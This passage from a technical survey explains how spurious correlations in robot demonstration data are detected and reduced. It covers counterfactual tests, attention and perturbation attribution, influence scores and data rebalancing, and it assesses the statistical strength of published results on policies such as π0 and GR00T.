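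Researchers could check this by replacing the answer pictures with portraits and using some of the commands from the face-block experiment. They would need to keep swapping the pictures' positions, because a preference for one side could look like a racial preference if one group's portraits always appeared there. InternVLA-M1 showed such a side preference on traffic signs, where it was right 87% of the time in one arrangement and 20% in the other.

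## How biases are detected

Researchers look for dataset bias by examining the training data, changing one thing in a scene to see how the robot responds, inspecting the inside of the trained network, and tracing failures to particular demonstrations. These methods give different kinds of evidence, and showing that a policy has learned a shortcut usually requires more than one.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
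|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the dataset | An irrelevant factor predicts the right action in the demonstrations | Whether the policy relies on it |
| Counterfactual tests | Changing a factor changes what the robot does | Which part of the training is responsible |
| Measurements inside the model | Which inputs the predicted movement depends on | Whether this decides success over a whole run |
| Tracing behaviour to demonstrations | Which demonstrations raise or lower the success rate | Which feature of those demonstrations matters |

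### From counts to behaviour

A policy can rely on a weak correlation even when a perfect cue is available. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, produced such a case with a Franka arm that pulls a target book from a shelf. If the book stands alone, the arm should pull it out horizontally. If another book lies on top, the arm should pull vertically so that the upper book doesn't fall. The 120 demonstrations linked the direction to the colour of the background:

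| Situation and correct movement | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Book alone, horizontal pull | 60 | 0 |
| Book under another, vertical pull | 20 | 40 |

The two movements are equally common overall, but three quarters of the demonstrations against a white background show a horizontal pull. The normalized mutual information that Xing and colleagues use is 0.48 between background and direction, and 1 between the presence of a second book and direction. These counts suggest that a policy should learn to look for the second book, whose presence or absence always predicts the right movement.

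A diffusion policy trained on these data succeeded in only 44% of runs against the white background. It often pulled horizontally even though another book lay on top. This fits Hermann and colleagues' results, since the background covers more of the image than the second book but is a less reliable cue. Counting alone would not have predicted this failure, and the diversity and disparity scores for Open X-Embodiment have the same limit.

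### How many runs a test needs

A counterfactual test gives stronger evidence that one factor affects a robot's behaviour when it includes more runs, but runs on a real robot are slow.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 26 of 48 runs, or 54%. If the runs are independent, the usual approximation for a 95% interval is

$$\hat p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate and $n$ the number of runs. Here the margin is 14 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 68%. Halving a margin takes four times as many runs. For a success rate near one half, a margin of 10 points takes about 96 runs and a margin of 5 points about 384. A comparison between two such policies, each with 48 runs, has a margin of about 20 points.

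In *ActGaze*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared π0.5 with a version they had trained further to attend to relevant parts of the image. Over four assembly and insertion tasks, the new version succeeded in 183 of 200 attempts and the original in 154. The difference is 14.5 percentage points with a margin of error of 7, which is good evidence of improvement. When the researchers scattered extra Lego bricks around the target, the new version succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts and the original in 13. This difference of 10 points, with a margin of error of 28, is too uncertain to show that the new version copes better with clutter.

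The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an arm never takes the wrong object in 20 attempts, the formula gives a margin of zero, yet a policy that takes the wrong object 14% of the time would still make no errors in about 5% of 20-attempt tests. The interval also covers only chance variation between runs of one trained policy in one set-up. Training the policy again or using another mug can move the result outside the interval.

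### Why an attention map is not enough

Researchers often inspect a policy by plotting its attention weights over the camera image. The action tokens draw most from the brightest patches. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Foresight Actionable*, did this for a policy that derives its movements from the internal features of a video-prediction model. When the robot had to grasp a banana with its right hand, the attention spread to the idle left hand and the table. They point out that such a map shows where the action-producing part of the network reads from, but not which regions affect the action.

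An image patch can receive most of a network's attention without determining the action. Suppose a network multiplies the values from two patches by their attention weights, adds the results, and moves the arm right if the total is positive and left if it is negative. A background patch has a weight of 0.9 and always supplies the value 0.1. The patch with the mug has a weight of 0.1 and supplies 5 if the mug is on the right and −5 if it is on the left. The total is 0.59 or −0.41, so the mug alone decides the direction, although the background receives nine times the attention. In a real network, earlier layers can also move information about the mug into the token for a background patch, so the policy may not use what the camera saw in a patch that appears bright on an attention map.

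Zhu and colleagues found that only 16.3% of the original π0.5 policy's attention fell on regions that annotators had marked as relevant, yet the policy succeeded in 77% of attempts at tasks with tolerances of a few millimetres or less. Whether 16.3% is low depends on the size of the marked regions. If they covered 5% of the image, they would have received more than three times the attention expected from an even spread.

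Kachaev and colleagues' linear classifiers can't show that a policy uses the information they find. Activation patching tests this more directly by copying internal activity from a run with one instruction into a run with another and measuring how the movement changes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* reports that in GR00T N1.7, words for directions had large effects on the action while barely changing the internal representation, so a search for the largest internal changes would have missed them. Attribution patching, which estimates the same effect with less computation, agreed closely with full patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, especially in its early layers.

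### Altering part of the image

Attribution by intervention changes a region of the image and measures how far the predicted movement shifts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, make 100 copies of the image at a given moment and blur a different random set of patches in each. The policy predicts a movement for every copy. The score of patch $i$ is

$$S_i=\frac{1}{Nq}\sum_{k=1}^{N} b_{ki}\,\lVert \hat a_k-a\rVert^{2}$$

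where $N$ is the number of copies, $a$ is the movement predicted from the intact image, $\hat a_k$ is the one predicted from copy $k$, $b_{ki}$ is 1 if patch $i$ is blurred in that copy and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is the probability of blurring a patch. The score is therefore roughly the average shift across the copies in which patch $i$ was blurred. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) extends the procedure to instructions, deleting words or replacing them with their opposites.

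Zhang and colleagues then calculate the Nuisance Mass Ratio, the share of the highest-scoring patches that lies on things irrelevant to the task, such as walls, reflections and distractor objects. For π0.5 on 41 simulated tasks, with 25 trials per task in each of five repetitions, the ratio correlated with success at −0.77, meaning the policy tended to succeed less often when it depended more on irrelevant regions.

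This was the strongest result from five cut-offs for what counts as high-scoring. The tasks included 18 that the policy had trained on and 23 that it hadn't. Unfamiliar tasks could both lower success and spread the policy's sensitivity across the image, which would produce a correlation even if reliance on the background caused few of the failures. Testing the relation separately within familiar and unfamiliar tasks would help show whether this explains the correlation.

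The ratio can't detect some biases. The robot's own arm counts as relevant, so the ratio would not reveal the copycat problem. It would also not reveal an instruction shortcut, which works through the words rather than an irrelevant patch. Nor can it isolate the effect of camera angle, which changes every patch in the image.

The outcome also depends on what replaces the altered region. Qiu and colleagues replaced the video model's internal features for each location and measured the change in action. In one example, replacing features with average values had the greatest effect at a person in the background, while replacing them with zeros made the whole background appear influential. In the same policy, altering the region where hand and object meet had 8.41 times the effect of altering the background when they used average values, 1.95 times when they used zeros and 0.99 times when they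 shuffled the features. The example with the person is probably not typical, because the contact region had much more effect than the background with average values.

Zhu and colleagues score an image region by blurring it and measuring how much the policy's prediction error rises. Blurred or blanked images are unlike anything in training, so the policy may be responding partly to the damage itself. For this reason, they advise treating such scores as estimates of relevance, not as strong causal effects. The scores also can't show on their own that a policy is biased. When demonstrations contain a spurious correlation, the irrelevant cue helps predict the recorded movement, so a high score shows that the policy uses the cue, but a person still has to judge whether the policy should use it.

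A low score is also ambiguous, because other parts of the image may supply the same information. If both the tablecloth and the wall show which task is under way, blurring only one may have no effect. Zhu and colleagues similarly note that one camera view can make up for the loss of another.

Most of these measurements also cover only a single moment. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) points out that existing work on the models' internals doesn't directly measure how an input affects final success through later states and actions. A small deviation may disappear once the next image arrives, or it may bring the gripper down on the wrong object. Finding out which happens requires altering the input during complete runs.

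### Tracing failures to demonstrations

The most direct way to measure one demonstration's effect would be to remove it, retrain the policy and test the robot again. Doing this for every demonstration in the bookshelf data would take 120 retrainings and, at 25 test runs each, 3,000 test runs, still far too few to detect so small an effect. An influence function estimates the effect without retraining.

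Agia and colleagues give each run a return of 1 for success and −1 for failure. The policy's expected return $J$ therefore corresponds to a success rate of $(1+J)/2$. They then calculate how $J$ would change if training gave a demonstration $\xi$ slightly more weight, $\epsilon$:

$$\Psi(\xi)=\left.\frac{dJ}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-\,\nabla_\theta J^{\top}\,\mathbf{H}^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\xi)$$

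The formula is easiest to read from the right. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell(\xi)$ measures how the error on the demonstration changes with each of the policy's weights $\theta$. The Hessian $\mathbf{H}$ describes how the total training error curves around the trained weights. Multiplying the gradient by $-\mathbf{H}^{-1}$ gives the shift in weights that the extra emphasis would cause, and $\nabla_\theta J$ measures how that shift would affect the expected return.

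Suppose a policy has a single weight, with $\nabla_\theta \ell(\xi)=-0.5$, $\mathbf{H}=2$ and $\nabla_\theta J=-0.8$. For each unit of $\epsilon$, emphasising the demonstration moves the weight by 0.25 and changes the return by $-0.8\times 0.25=-0.2$, so the demonstration is harmful. If it is one of 100, removing it corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/100$, which should raise the return by about 0.002 and the success rate by 0.1 percentage points.

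No one can calculate $\nabla_\theta J$ directly, because success depends on how the world responds to the robot. Agia and colleagues therefore estimate the influence from $m$ test runs:

$$\Psi(\xi)\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\tau}\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is a run of $T$ steps with return $R(\tau)$. $\Psi_a$ estimates how much more likely the policy would be to take action $a'$ in situation $s'$ if training put more weight on the demonstrated step $(s,a)$. A demonstration's score rises if it made the actions in successful runs more likely, and falls if it made the actions in failed runs more likely.

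In the bookshelf task, this method gave low scores to horizontal pulls against a white background. Each recording showed a correct way to remove a book that stood alone, but together they did harm because there were too many of them relative to vertical pulls against white. After Agia and colleagues used the scores to rebalance the data, a newly trained policy succeeded in 21 of 25 runs (84%), compared with 11 of 25 before. This improvement of 40 percentage points has a margin of error of about 24 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

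Demo-SCORE, a rival method, trains a classifier to distinguish situations in successful runs from those in failed ones, then keeps the demonstrations that most resemble success. The background was white in every test run, so the classifier could not use it to tell success from failure, but it could use the stacked book. Agia and colleagues report that the classifier appeared to link the failures to the book. Discarding demonstrations on that basis would remove the vertical pulls and strengthen the original correlation.

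The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Demo-SCORE. Agia and colleagues wrote their own implementation and used 25 runs from one stage of training, though the method normally uses runs from several stages. But more runs would not fix the underlying problem if the background never varied in the tests.

Influence scores can also work when every run fails. In another task, the arm had to tuck a box under a shelf. The box was slid in 80 demonstrations and picked up and placed in 40. The trained policy always slid it. When the researchers changed how the weight was distributed inside the box, every attempt failed, so Demo-SCORE had no successful runs to learn from. CUPID lowered the scores of the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on the demonstrations it selected succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs.

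*Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses influence functions differently, scoring demonstrations by their effect on prediction error in a validation set. This is easier to compute because it needs no robot runs. But if the validation set has the same mix as the bookshelf data, horizontal pulls against a white background will probably score as useful, since they help predict similar pulls in that set. The choice of runs also matters for CUPID. Agia and colleagues tested only against a white background, so their result doesn't show how the new policy would handle a single book against a dark background, a combination that no demonstration contained.

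The scores are approximations, too. *TUCO* (2026) lists conditions for the formula that large networks may not meet, including an invertible Hessian. Agia and colleagues use an approximate Hessian and compress the gradients. For diffusion policies, they also replace the probability of an action with another quantity, because the more obvious substitute rarely linked test situations to similar training examples. Even so, the calculation takes about as much computation as training the policy. In simulation, the ranking of demonstrations stabilized after 25 to 50 runs on two tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. The best support for the scores is that policies improved after retraining.

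CUPID only ranks demonstrations, so someone has to look at the lowest-ranked ones and work out what they share. This was easy in the bookshelf task because the researchers had planted the correlation. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, combines this kind of tracing with monitors that check for inconsistent movement or a lack of progress while the robot works. An arm may move consistently while picking up the wrong object, so a monitor that checks only movement could miss the error that tracing is meant to explain.

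### An audit of an invented policy

Suppose a laboratory trains a policy on 400 demonstrations of putting either a mug or a bowl in a box. Both objects are always on the table, and each is the target in 200 demonstrations. These numbers are invented.

Auditors first list every factor that might have varied during recording, including factors missing from the policy's input, such as who operated the arm. They then cross-tabulate each factor with the requested object and calculate the normalized mutual information between the two.

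| Factor | Mug demonstrations | Bowl demonstrations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target on the left | 104 of 200 | 98 of 200 | 0.00 |
| Blue tablecloth (otherwise grey) | 180 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 0.53 |
| Operator A (otherwise B) | 160 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 0.28 |
| Camera at standard height | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 0.00 |

The tablecloth is the most likely source of bias, because a policy that used only the cloth as a cue would choose the right object 90% of the time. The operator isn't visible in the policy's input and could affect it only through traces such as a habitual starting pose. The camera's height never changed, so the policy has not been trained on images from other heights.

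Next, the auditors change one factor at a time, using the same 50 layouts for every condition. They record which object the gripper touches first and whether the task succeeds.

| Request | Change | Mug first | Bowl first | Neither | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | None (blue cloth) | 47 | 2 | 1 | 42 |
| Mug | Grey cloth | 21 | 27 | 2 | 18 |
| Mug | Mug and bowl trade places | 46 | 3 | 1 | 41 |
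| Mug | Camera 10 cm higher | 46 | 2 | 2 | 24 |
| Bowl | None (grey cloth) | 3 | 46 | 1 | 43 |
| Bowl | Blue cloth | 25 | 24 | 1 | 21 |

The arm succeeds 18 times with the grey cloth and 24 times with the higher camera. This difference of 12 percentage points has a margin of error of 19, so success rates alone don't clearly distinguish the two conditions. The object the arm touches first distinguishes them clearly. With the grey cloth, the arm goes to the wrong object in 27 of 50 runs (54%, ±14 points). With the higher camera, it almost always goes to the mug but often fails to complete the task, so the fault lies in the grasp or what follows it.

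The request for the bowl rules out the possibility that the mug was merely hard to see on grey cloth, because then changing the cloth should not send the arm to the mug when someone asks for the bowl. The auditors should also repeat any surprising result with fresh runs, because testing ten harmless factors at the usual 5% threshold gives them about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

To trace the failures, the auditors calculate influence scores from the 50 runs in which the mug was requested on grey cloth. Of the 40 lowest-scoring demonstrations, 36 show the bowl on grey cloth. Such demonstrations make up 45% of the data, so a random sample of 40 would include about 18. The auditors shouldn't simply delete them, because the policy needs them when someone asks for the bowl on that cloth.

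Researchers can test whether the link between cloth and object in the training data makes the policy take the bowl on grey cloth. They train one new policy on 20 demonstrations of each combination of object and cloth, and another on 80 demonstrations drawn at random from the original data. Both may be clumsier than the original policy because they have far less data to learn from. But if only the policy trained on balanced data stops taking the bowl on grey cloth, the link was the cause.

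Changing one factor at a time can miss a cue when the policy can rely on another cue instead. Suppose a lamp was usually on and the same cloth was usually on the table during the mug demonstrations. If auditors change only the cloth, the policy might still pick the mug because the lamp is on, and the cloth would seem to have no effect. Testing every combination of factors quickly becomes impractical. Ten factors with two values each have 1,024 combinations, so testing each combination 50 times would take 51,200 runs.

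The most serious gap is a correlation that nobody thought to list. For example, the laboratory may have recorded most of the mug demonstrations in the afternoon, when a window frame casts a shadow on the wall. The cross-table has no row for the shadow, and if the auditors also work in the afternoon, it will be there in every test. The fault might then appear only when someone runs the robot in the morning. As a partial safeguard, the auditors could mask both objects in the first frame of each demonstration and train a separate classifier for each cloth to predict the request. If a classifier beats chance on new frames, something else in the picture is correlated with the request, but this result doesn't identify it or show that the policy uses it.

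## Reducing bias by changing the data

When an audit links a policy's errors to a pattern in its demonstrations, the most direct remedy is to record new demonstrations that break the pattern. Xing and colleagues tried this on the real arm whose π0 policy had followed the camera angle instead of the instruction. In the original data, the arm had put a tissue bag on a plate in 20 demonstrations filmed only from the left, and a snack bag in another 20 filmed only by a second camera on the right. Both bags were on the table every time.

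For the test, they swapped the pairs and ran ten trials of each new pair. For example, they asked for the snack bag while the policy received images from the left camera. The policy succeeded in 20% of trials. Its shortcut score was 0.6, where 1 means it clearly carried out the camera's usual task every time.

### A third object seen by both cameras

Xing and colleagues then added demonstrations of a third task, putting paper in a basket, and filmed it from both sides. They also tried generating the missing camera views with software, which requires no new recordings.

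| Training data | Shortcut score | Success on swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With the third object, seen by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With synthetic views of the two bags | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object removed the shortcut even though no new demonstration showed either bag from the other side. In the original data, the left view always showed the tissue bag, so the policy could pick the right movement without using the instruction. In the new data, the left view appears in two tasks, so it no longer determines the movement. If the four combinations of task and camera are equally common, the normalized mutual information between task and camera falls from 1 to 0.4. Xing and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to disregard the viewpoint from the paper task and applied this to the bags.

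Success improved by 55 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 26, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The score of 0 in 20 trials is less conclusive, since a true rate of up to about 14% remains plausible. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of sharing an object between cameras. Adding the third object also added demonstrations and another instruction, either of which might have made the policy respond more to the words. Filming the paper task from only one side would have separated these effects.

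If the result holds for larger collections, laboratories could avoid a lot of recording. Ten laboratories that each film a different object would need to record 100 combinations to show every object in every laboratory. Recording one shared object in all ten would add only ten combinations to the ten they already have. But the experiment had two cameras and three tasks, and nobody knows how many shared objects a collection the size of Open X-Embodiment would need.

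A laboratory can also remove a spurious correlation by keeping the irrelevant factor constant. Xing and colleagues recommend fixing factors that are unimportant or hard to vary and systematically varying the rest. However, if the camera is fixed, the training data contain only one viewpoint, and the policy may fail when someone moves the camera.

### Generating the missing combinations

Xing and colleagues created the synthetic views with ZeroNVS, a model that generates an image of a scene from a new angle. They made a right-hand version of every left-hand image and vice versa, so every task appeared from both sides. In theory, this removes any link between task and camera. The policy still scored 20 points lower than with the third object, but the margin of error on that gap is about 29 points, so the test doesn't show which remedy works better.

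Synthetic images could leave part of the shortcut in place. Every real left-hand image still shows the tissue-bag task, because the left-hand images of the snack-bag task are all synthetic. If the generator leaves visible traces, a policy could learn to associate real left-hand images with the tissue bag. It would then make the old mistake in tests, where all the images are real. This could explain the remaining errors, but Xing and colleagues didn't test it.

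They also swapped objects between images. In this experiment, a banana appeared only before the left camera on a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon only before the right camera on a bare table. The procedure has three steps:

1. Software cuts the target objects out of the first frame of every demonstration and stores them in a library.
2. It erases the target from each image of a demonstration and fills in the background.
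3. It pastes a different object where the target was, then puts the original object elsewhere in the scene as a distractor.

Changing the data turns a movement towards the banana into an example of reaching for a watermelon on the yellow tablecloth. On the real arm, the shortcut score fell from 0.8 to about 0.25. It also fell from 1.0 in the SIMPLER simulator, where Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 242 successful runs by other policies.

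These scores measure which task the arm attempted, not whether it succeeded. Xing and colleagues chose this measure because their version of the procedure cut out and filled in objects imprecisely. Swapping objects could also make grasping worse, because the recorded movement still fits the original object. If a watermelon replaced a banana in the images, for example, the policy would learn to close the gripper too far. The method is therefore safest when the objects are similar in size and shape.

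The original demonstrations in this experiment also showed one fruit at a time, so only the edited images required the policy to choose between two. Part of the improvement may come from training on scenes that require a choice, which demonstrators could have provided by leaving both fruits on the table.

### How many synthetic images to add

Synthetic images may help, but adding too many could do harm if they contain flaws. Tong and colleagues studied this tradeoff with a generator that edits whole videos. It changes the first frame according to a text prompt, which might ask for a new background or dusk lighting, and then repaints the rest of the video to match in every camera view. The outlines of the original footage guide the repainting so that the arm's motion stays the same.

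Researchers trained π0 to fold cloth on 200 real recordings and different amounts of synthetic video. For each mixture, they measured the squared error between predicted and recorded movements on familiar-looking video and on video with a changed appearance.

| Real to synthetic | Error, changed appearance | Error, familiar appearance | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.0700 | 0.0021 | 0 |
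| 1:1 | 0.0010 | 0.0036 | 56.4 |
| 1:2 | 0.0010 | 0.0034 | 60.3 |
| 1:3 | 0.0242 | 0.0037 | 36.6 |
| 1:4 | 0.0015 | 0.0037 | 53.9 |
| 1:5 | 0.0018 | 0.0048 | 41.5 |

The robustness score rises when the error on changed video falls, and falls when the error on familiar video rises. Tong and colleagues interpret the drop at 1:3 as a phase transition, beyond which synthetic data destabilise training. But the score recovers at 1:4, so the drop doesn't look like a lasting breakdown. One unlucky training run could produce such a dip, and repeating the training at each ratio would show whether it is real. Every mixture did, however, greatly reduce the error on changed video and raise the error on familiar video by at least 60%.

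Tong and colleagues also propose a way to choose the mixing ratio before training. They convert the images into feature vectors, find the direction in which the vectors vary most, and divide the vectors' average position along that direction by their spread. This signal-to-noise ratio was highest for the 1:1 mixture and lowest for 1:3, but its correlation with the robustness score across all six mixtures was only about 0.14. The signal-to-noise ratio was nearly the same for the real recordings alone, which scored 0 for robustness, as for the 1:5 mixture, which scored 41.5.

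The robot tests compare real data alone with one mixture of real data and synthetic video, using 20 trials per condition. On the task of picking up a toy, π0's success rate rose from 40% to 70% in familiar surroundings and from 5% to 85% against a new background. Diffusion Policy's rose from 0% to 85% against the new background. These gains are large enough to show that the synthetic video helped, but the tests can't show whether the ratio mattered because they included only one mixture.

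The improvement also addresses a different fault from the one in the two-camera experiment. Here, each policy failed because the new background was unfamiliar. It had learned a single task in surroundings that looked much alike, so the background didn't indicate which of several objects to pick up. Varied backgrounds help a policy cope with a new room, but they don't by themselves remove a correlation between rooms and tasks.

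### Choosing which combinations to record

Most data collectors can't record every combination of the factors in an instruction. Qi and colleagues study five factors with five or six values each, which combine to give 6,480 instructions. Their collection strategy uses the finding that policies rely more on some factors than on others, for example more on colour than on position.

One of their real-robot tasks is small enough to show the method. A UR5 arm must put a green, white, yellow or purple bun into one of four steamer baskets, which gives a grid of 16 combinations. Position ranks below colour, so it counts as the neglected factor. The collector proceeds as follows:

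1. Fix the neglected factor at one value and vary the other, which means putting all four colours into the first basket.
2. Add the diagonal of the grid: green in the first basket, white in the second, yellow in the third and purple in the fourth.
3. Add the cells just below the diagonal, so that the collector can move through the grid like a staircase, changing one factor at a time.

| Bun | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 | Basket 4 |
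|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Record | | | |
| White | Record | Record | | |
| Yellow | Record | Record | Record | |
| Purple | Record | | Record | Record |

The collector records nine of the 16 combinations, and the policy must generalise to the other seven. Three of the four colours now go with more than one basket, so a policy can't reliably choose the basket from the bun's colour.

Qi and colleagues also give pseudocode, but it produces a larger set. It varies each factor in turn and adds the cells on both sides of the diagonal, covering 14 of the 16 combinations without using the ranking. The robot experiments allowed only 12 factor changes during collection, and visiting 14 combinations takes at least 13, so the experiments must have used something closer to the nine cells above.

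The other two tasks were adding a named ingredient to one part of a pizza and performing one of four actions on a cup of a given colour. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of GR00T-N1.7 for each row of the table and tested each copy 48 times, three times per instruction. They compared their strategy with random sampling and with a simpler strategy of recording one row and one column of the grid.

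| Task | Demonstrations | Row and column | Random | Qi and colleagues' strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 100 | 22.9% | 37.5% | 54.2% |
| Bun | 200 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 64.6% |
| Pizza | 100 | 35.4% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Cup | 100 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 66.7% |

Across the four comparisons combined, the strategy beat random sampling by 16 points, with a margin of error of about 10. Qi and colleagues emphasise that on the bun task it did better with 100 demonstrations (54.2%, or 26 successes out of 48) than random sampling did with 200 (47.9%, or 23 out of 48), but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the strategy did about as well with half the demonstrations.

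With 100 demonstrations on the bun task, the strategy also beat recording all 16 combinations by a large margin. Qi and colleagues explain that full coverage leaves too few demonstrations for each combination, about six, whereas covering nine combinations allows about 11 each. Covering fewer combinations can therefore be better when demonstrations are scarce, if the policy can infer the rest.

It is less clear whether the ranking of factors produced the gain. Random sampling changes 1.5 factors per switch on average, so 12 changes allow about nine draws, some of them repeats. The staircase reaches its nine combinations in eight changes, leaving four changes for additional combinations. Because the tests cover all 16 instructions, recording more combinations leaves fewer new ones for the policy to handle. In simulation, GR00T-N1.7 also showed hardly any preference between the factors in these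 three tasks. Its dominance scores were between 6.8% and 9.5%, which an evenly balanced policy could reach by chance. Yet the strategy gained 13 to 19 points over random sampling in every task. Reversing the ranking, by recording a row of the grid instead of the column, would show whether it matters.

In simulation, the strategy beat both alternatives in most settings. With all five factors varying, it did better with 400 demonstrations than they did with 800. It clearly lost when π0.5 had to learn combinations of verb and size. There, π0.5 succeeded in 51% of attempts with the strategy, compared with 68% with random sampling. With 600 test runs each, chance variation between runs can't explain that gap.

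Qi and colleagues say their strategy did worse than random sampling because size is hard to judge, which makes additional demonstrations of it less useful. But random sampling had the same budget and faced the same difficulty with size, so this doesn't explain why it did better. Their strategy also had no advantage when colour and size varied together. A collector who wants a policy to follow words such as "smaller" therefore has little reason to prefer their strategy.

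### Evening out the demonstrators' speed

Some work described as debiasing deals with the speed of demonstrations rather than the choice of object. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, studied AgiBot World, a dataset of over a million demonstrations by one type of two-armed robot. They found that differences in the operators' speed made the demonstrations harder to learn from.

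Suppose a policy predicts chunks of 30 steps, and two operators move the gripper along the same path from a loaf of bread to a plate. In 30 steps, the faster operator reaches the plate and the slower one gets halfway. The policy then has to learn two different chunks for nearly the same image, although the operators differed only in speed.

To remove this difference, Shi and colleagues train a small network to predict the usual amount of movement for a given set of camera images. For each training example, they then choose how much of the recording to use:

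$$L=\arg\min_{L'}\big|\,\hat v(o_t)-v(a_{t:t+L'})\,\big|$$

Here $\hat v(o_t)$ is the amount of movement predicted from the images $o_t$, and $v(a_{t:t+L'})$ is the amount the operator made in the next $L'$ steps. The method chooses the length $L$ that brings the two closest together. If the network predicts 12 units of movement, which the fast operator covers in 20 steps and the slow one in 40, the method takes 20 steps from the fast recording and 40 from the slow one. It then resamples both to 30 steps, so the policy learns from similar action sequences.

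When Shi and colleagues applied this method in both pretraining and fine-tuning, the average score across four real-robot tasks rose from 0.46 to 0.53. The score gives partial credit for each part of a task. Increasing the pretraining demonstrations from about 100,000 to 250,000 produced the same gain. The method isn't suitable for tasks such as table tennis, where speed itself matters.

Shi and colleagues deliberately preserve differences in the path, such as passing an object on the left or the right, because these can be valid alternatives. If every operator took pots by the left handle, the corrected data would still contain only that grasp. The result therefore shows that uneven speed wastes data, but not that the correction reduces a preference for certain objects, grasp points or hands.

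### Interfering with the demonstrator

Demonstrators who work undisturbed seldom get into difficult situations, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get out of them. In *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies*, Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a second person interfere while an operator steered robot arms to pack groceries. The second person might turn an object, block a space or put a packed item back on the table, and the operator carried on from there without resetting the scene. The researchers used the recordings for midtraining, a stage between a policy's general pretraining and its training for a particular task.

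Kshitiz and colleagues measured data variety by counting distinct moves between states. In the simulated task, a box of crackers can be on the table or in one of three trays, so 12 moves are possible. Ordinary demonstrations contained three of these moves, and disturbed ones contained seven. In real-world packing, the disturbed recordings contained 125 distinct moves across all objects, compared with 72 in the same number of hours of ordinary recording. Nearly all the increase remained when they counted only places that occurred in both sets.

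This interference addresses a correlation that varying the background would not. If a box in a given place always moves the same way next, a policy can learn the movement from the place alone. With interference, the box can move in several ways from the same place. The interference may also discourage a policy from continuing its previous movement, because the operator often had to change course. That matters here because the policy receives its last 120 actions as input, which would otherwise make it prone to the copycat problem.

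In simulation, a π0.5 policy trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 54.7% of attempts, and one trained on the disturbed recordings succeeded in 69.7%. On long tasks not seen in training, the success rates were 39.2% and 57.6%, respectively. Kshitiz and colleagues link the gain to useful retries and steady progress late in the task.

The researchers chose tasks that remain hard even when a planner tells the policy which item to move next, so the gain mainly reflects how well the arms carry out each step. To test whether interference reduces bias in choosing objects, researchers would need to count the items that the arms pack without instructions to do so.

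### Whether more data is enough

Changing which demonstrations people record would matter less if more data alone removed the bias. Xing and colleagues argue that it won't, and that adding data with the same fragmented structure can harm generalization. Results from the Chinese company Xiaomi seem to conflict with this. According to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models when training robots*, success in unfamiliar environments rose from about 25% to 75% as the company added training data. Its researchers found no point where more data stopped helping, and more data helped much more than a larger model did.

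Xiaomi's data differ from the pool that Xing and colleagues criticise. People recorded over 100,000 hours with handheld grippers in more than 1,700 environments, including homes, offices, shops and factories. The cameras were mounted on the grippers, which avoids the fixed viewpoints that can identify a laboratory. Xiaomi then also trained the model on robot recordings, some from open datasets. The result therefore shows that a policy keeps improving with more data from a large, varied collection made mostly with one kind of device, but not what happens when the added data come from another 20 laboratories with their own rooms, cameras and tasks.

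The warning from Xing and colleagues has a narrow basis too. Apart from their theory, it rests mainly on the experiment that gave each task its own viewpoint and kept the number of demonstrations per task the same. That experiment shows that badly arranged variety does harm, but not that a larger dataset would. They also cite developers who left out or gave less weight to fragmented parts of Open X-Embodiment and got better policies, but those parts may have had other faults, such as clumsy demonstrations.

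Shi and colleagues come closer to separating the effects of data quantity and composition. They pretrained the same model on three different tenths of AgiBot World and tested it on the same four tasks. The average score was 0.33 with a tenth of the settings, 0.36 with the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the test, and 0.46 with a tenth of the demonstrations from every task. They then kept the last composition and increased the data from 100,000 demonstrations to a million, which raised the score from 0.47 to 0.58. The best tenth thus scored 0.13 higher than the worst, slightly more than the 0.11 gained from ten times as much data.

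Adding demonstrations also brought diminishing returns. Shi and colleagues fitted a curve in which the gap to a perfect score is proportional to the number of demonstrations raised to the power of −0.08. On that curve, halving the gap would take several thousand times as much data. They fitted the curve to only four points, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that collectors can't rely on quantity alone.

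Shi and colleagues also pretrained one policy design on AgiBot World and compared it with a version pretrained on Open X-Embodiment. The Open X-Embodiment version had already trained on the type of arm used in one of the simulated tests. It did slightly better in that test with 125 fine-tuning demonstrations per task, but the AgiBot version caught up at 250 and was ahead with more. This fits the view that consistent data can be more useful than data pooled from many laboratories. But the two datasets also differ in operator skill and in how carefully people checked the recordings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fragmentation.

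None of these scaling results directly measures a grasping preference. A policy trained in 1,700 environments may succeed more often in a new kitchen because it grasps better, yet still reach for whatever people usually pick up in kitchens. The Decoder raises a similar doubt about Physical Intelligence's π0.7, which drew criticism because its apparent ability to generalize may have come from recalling similar training data.

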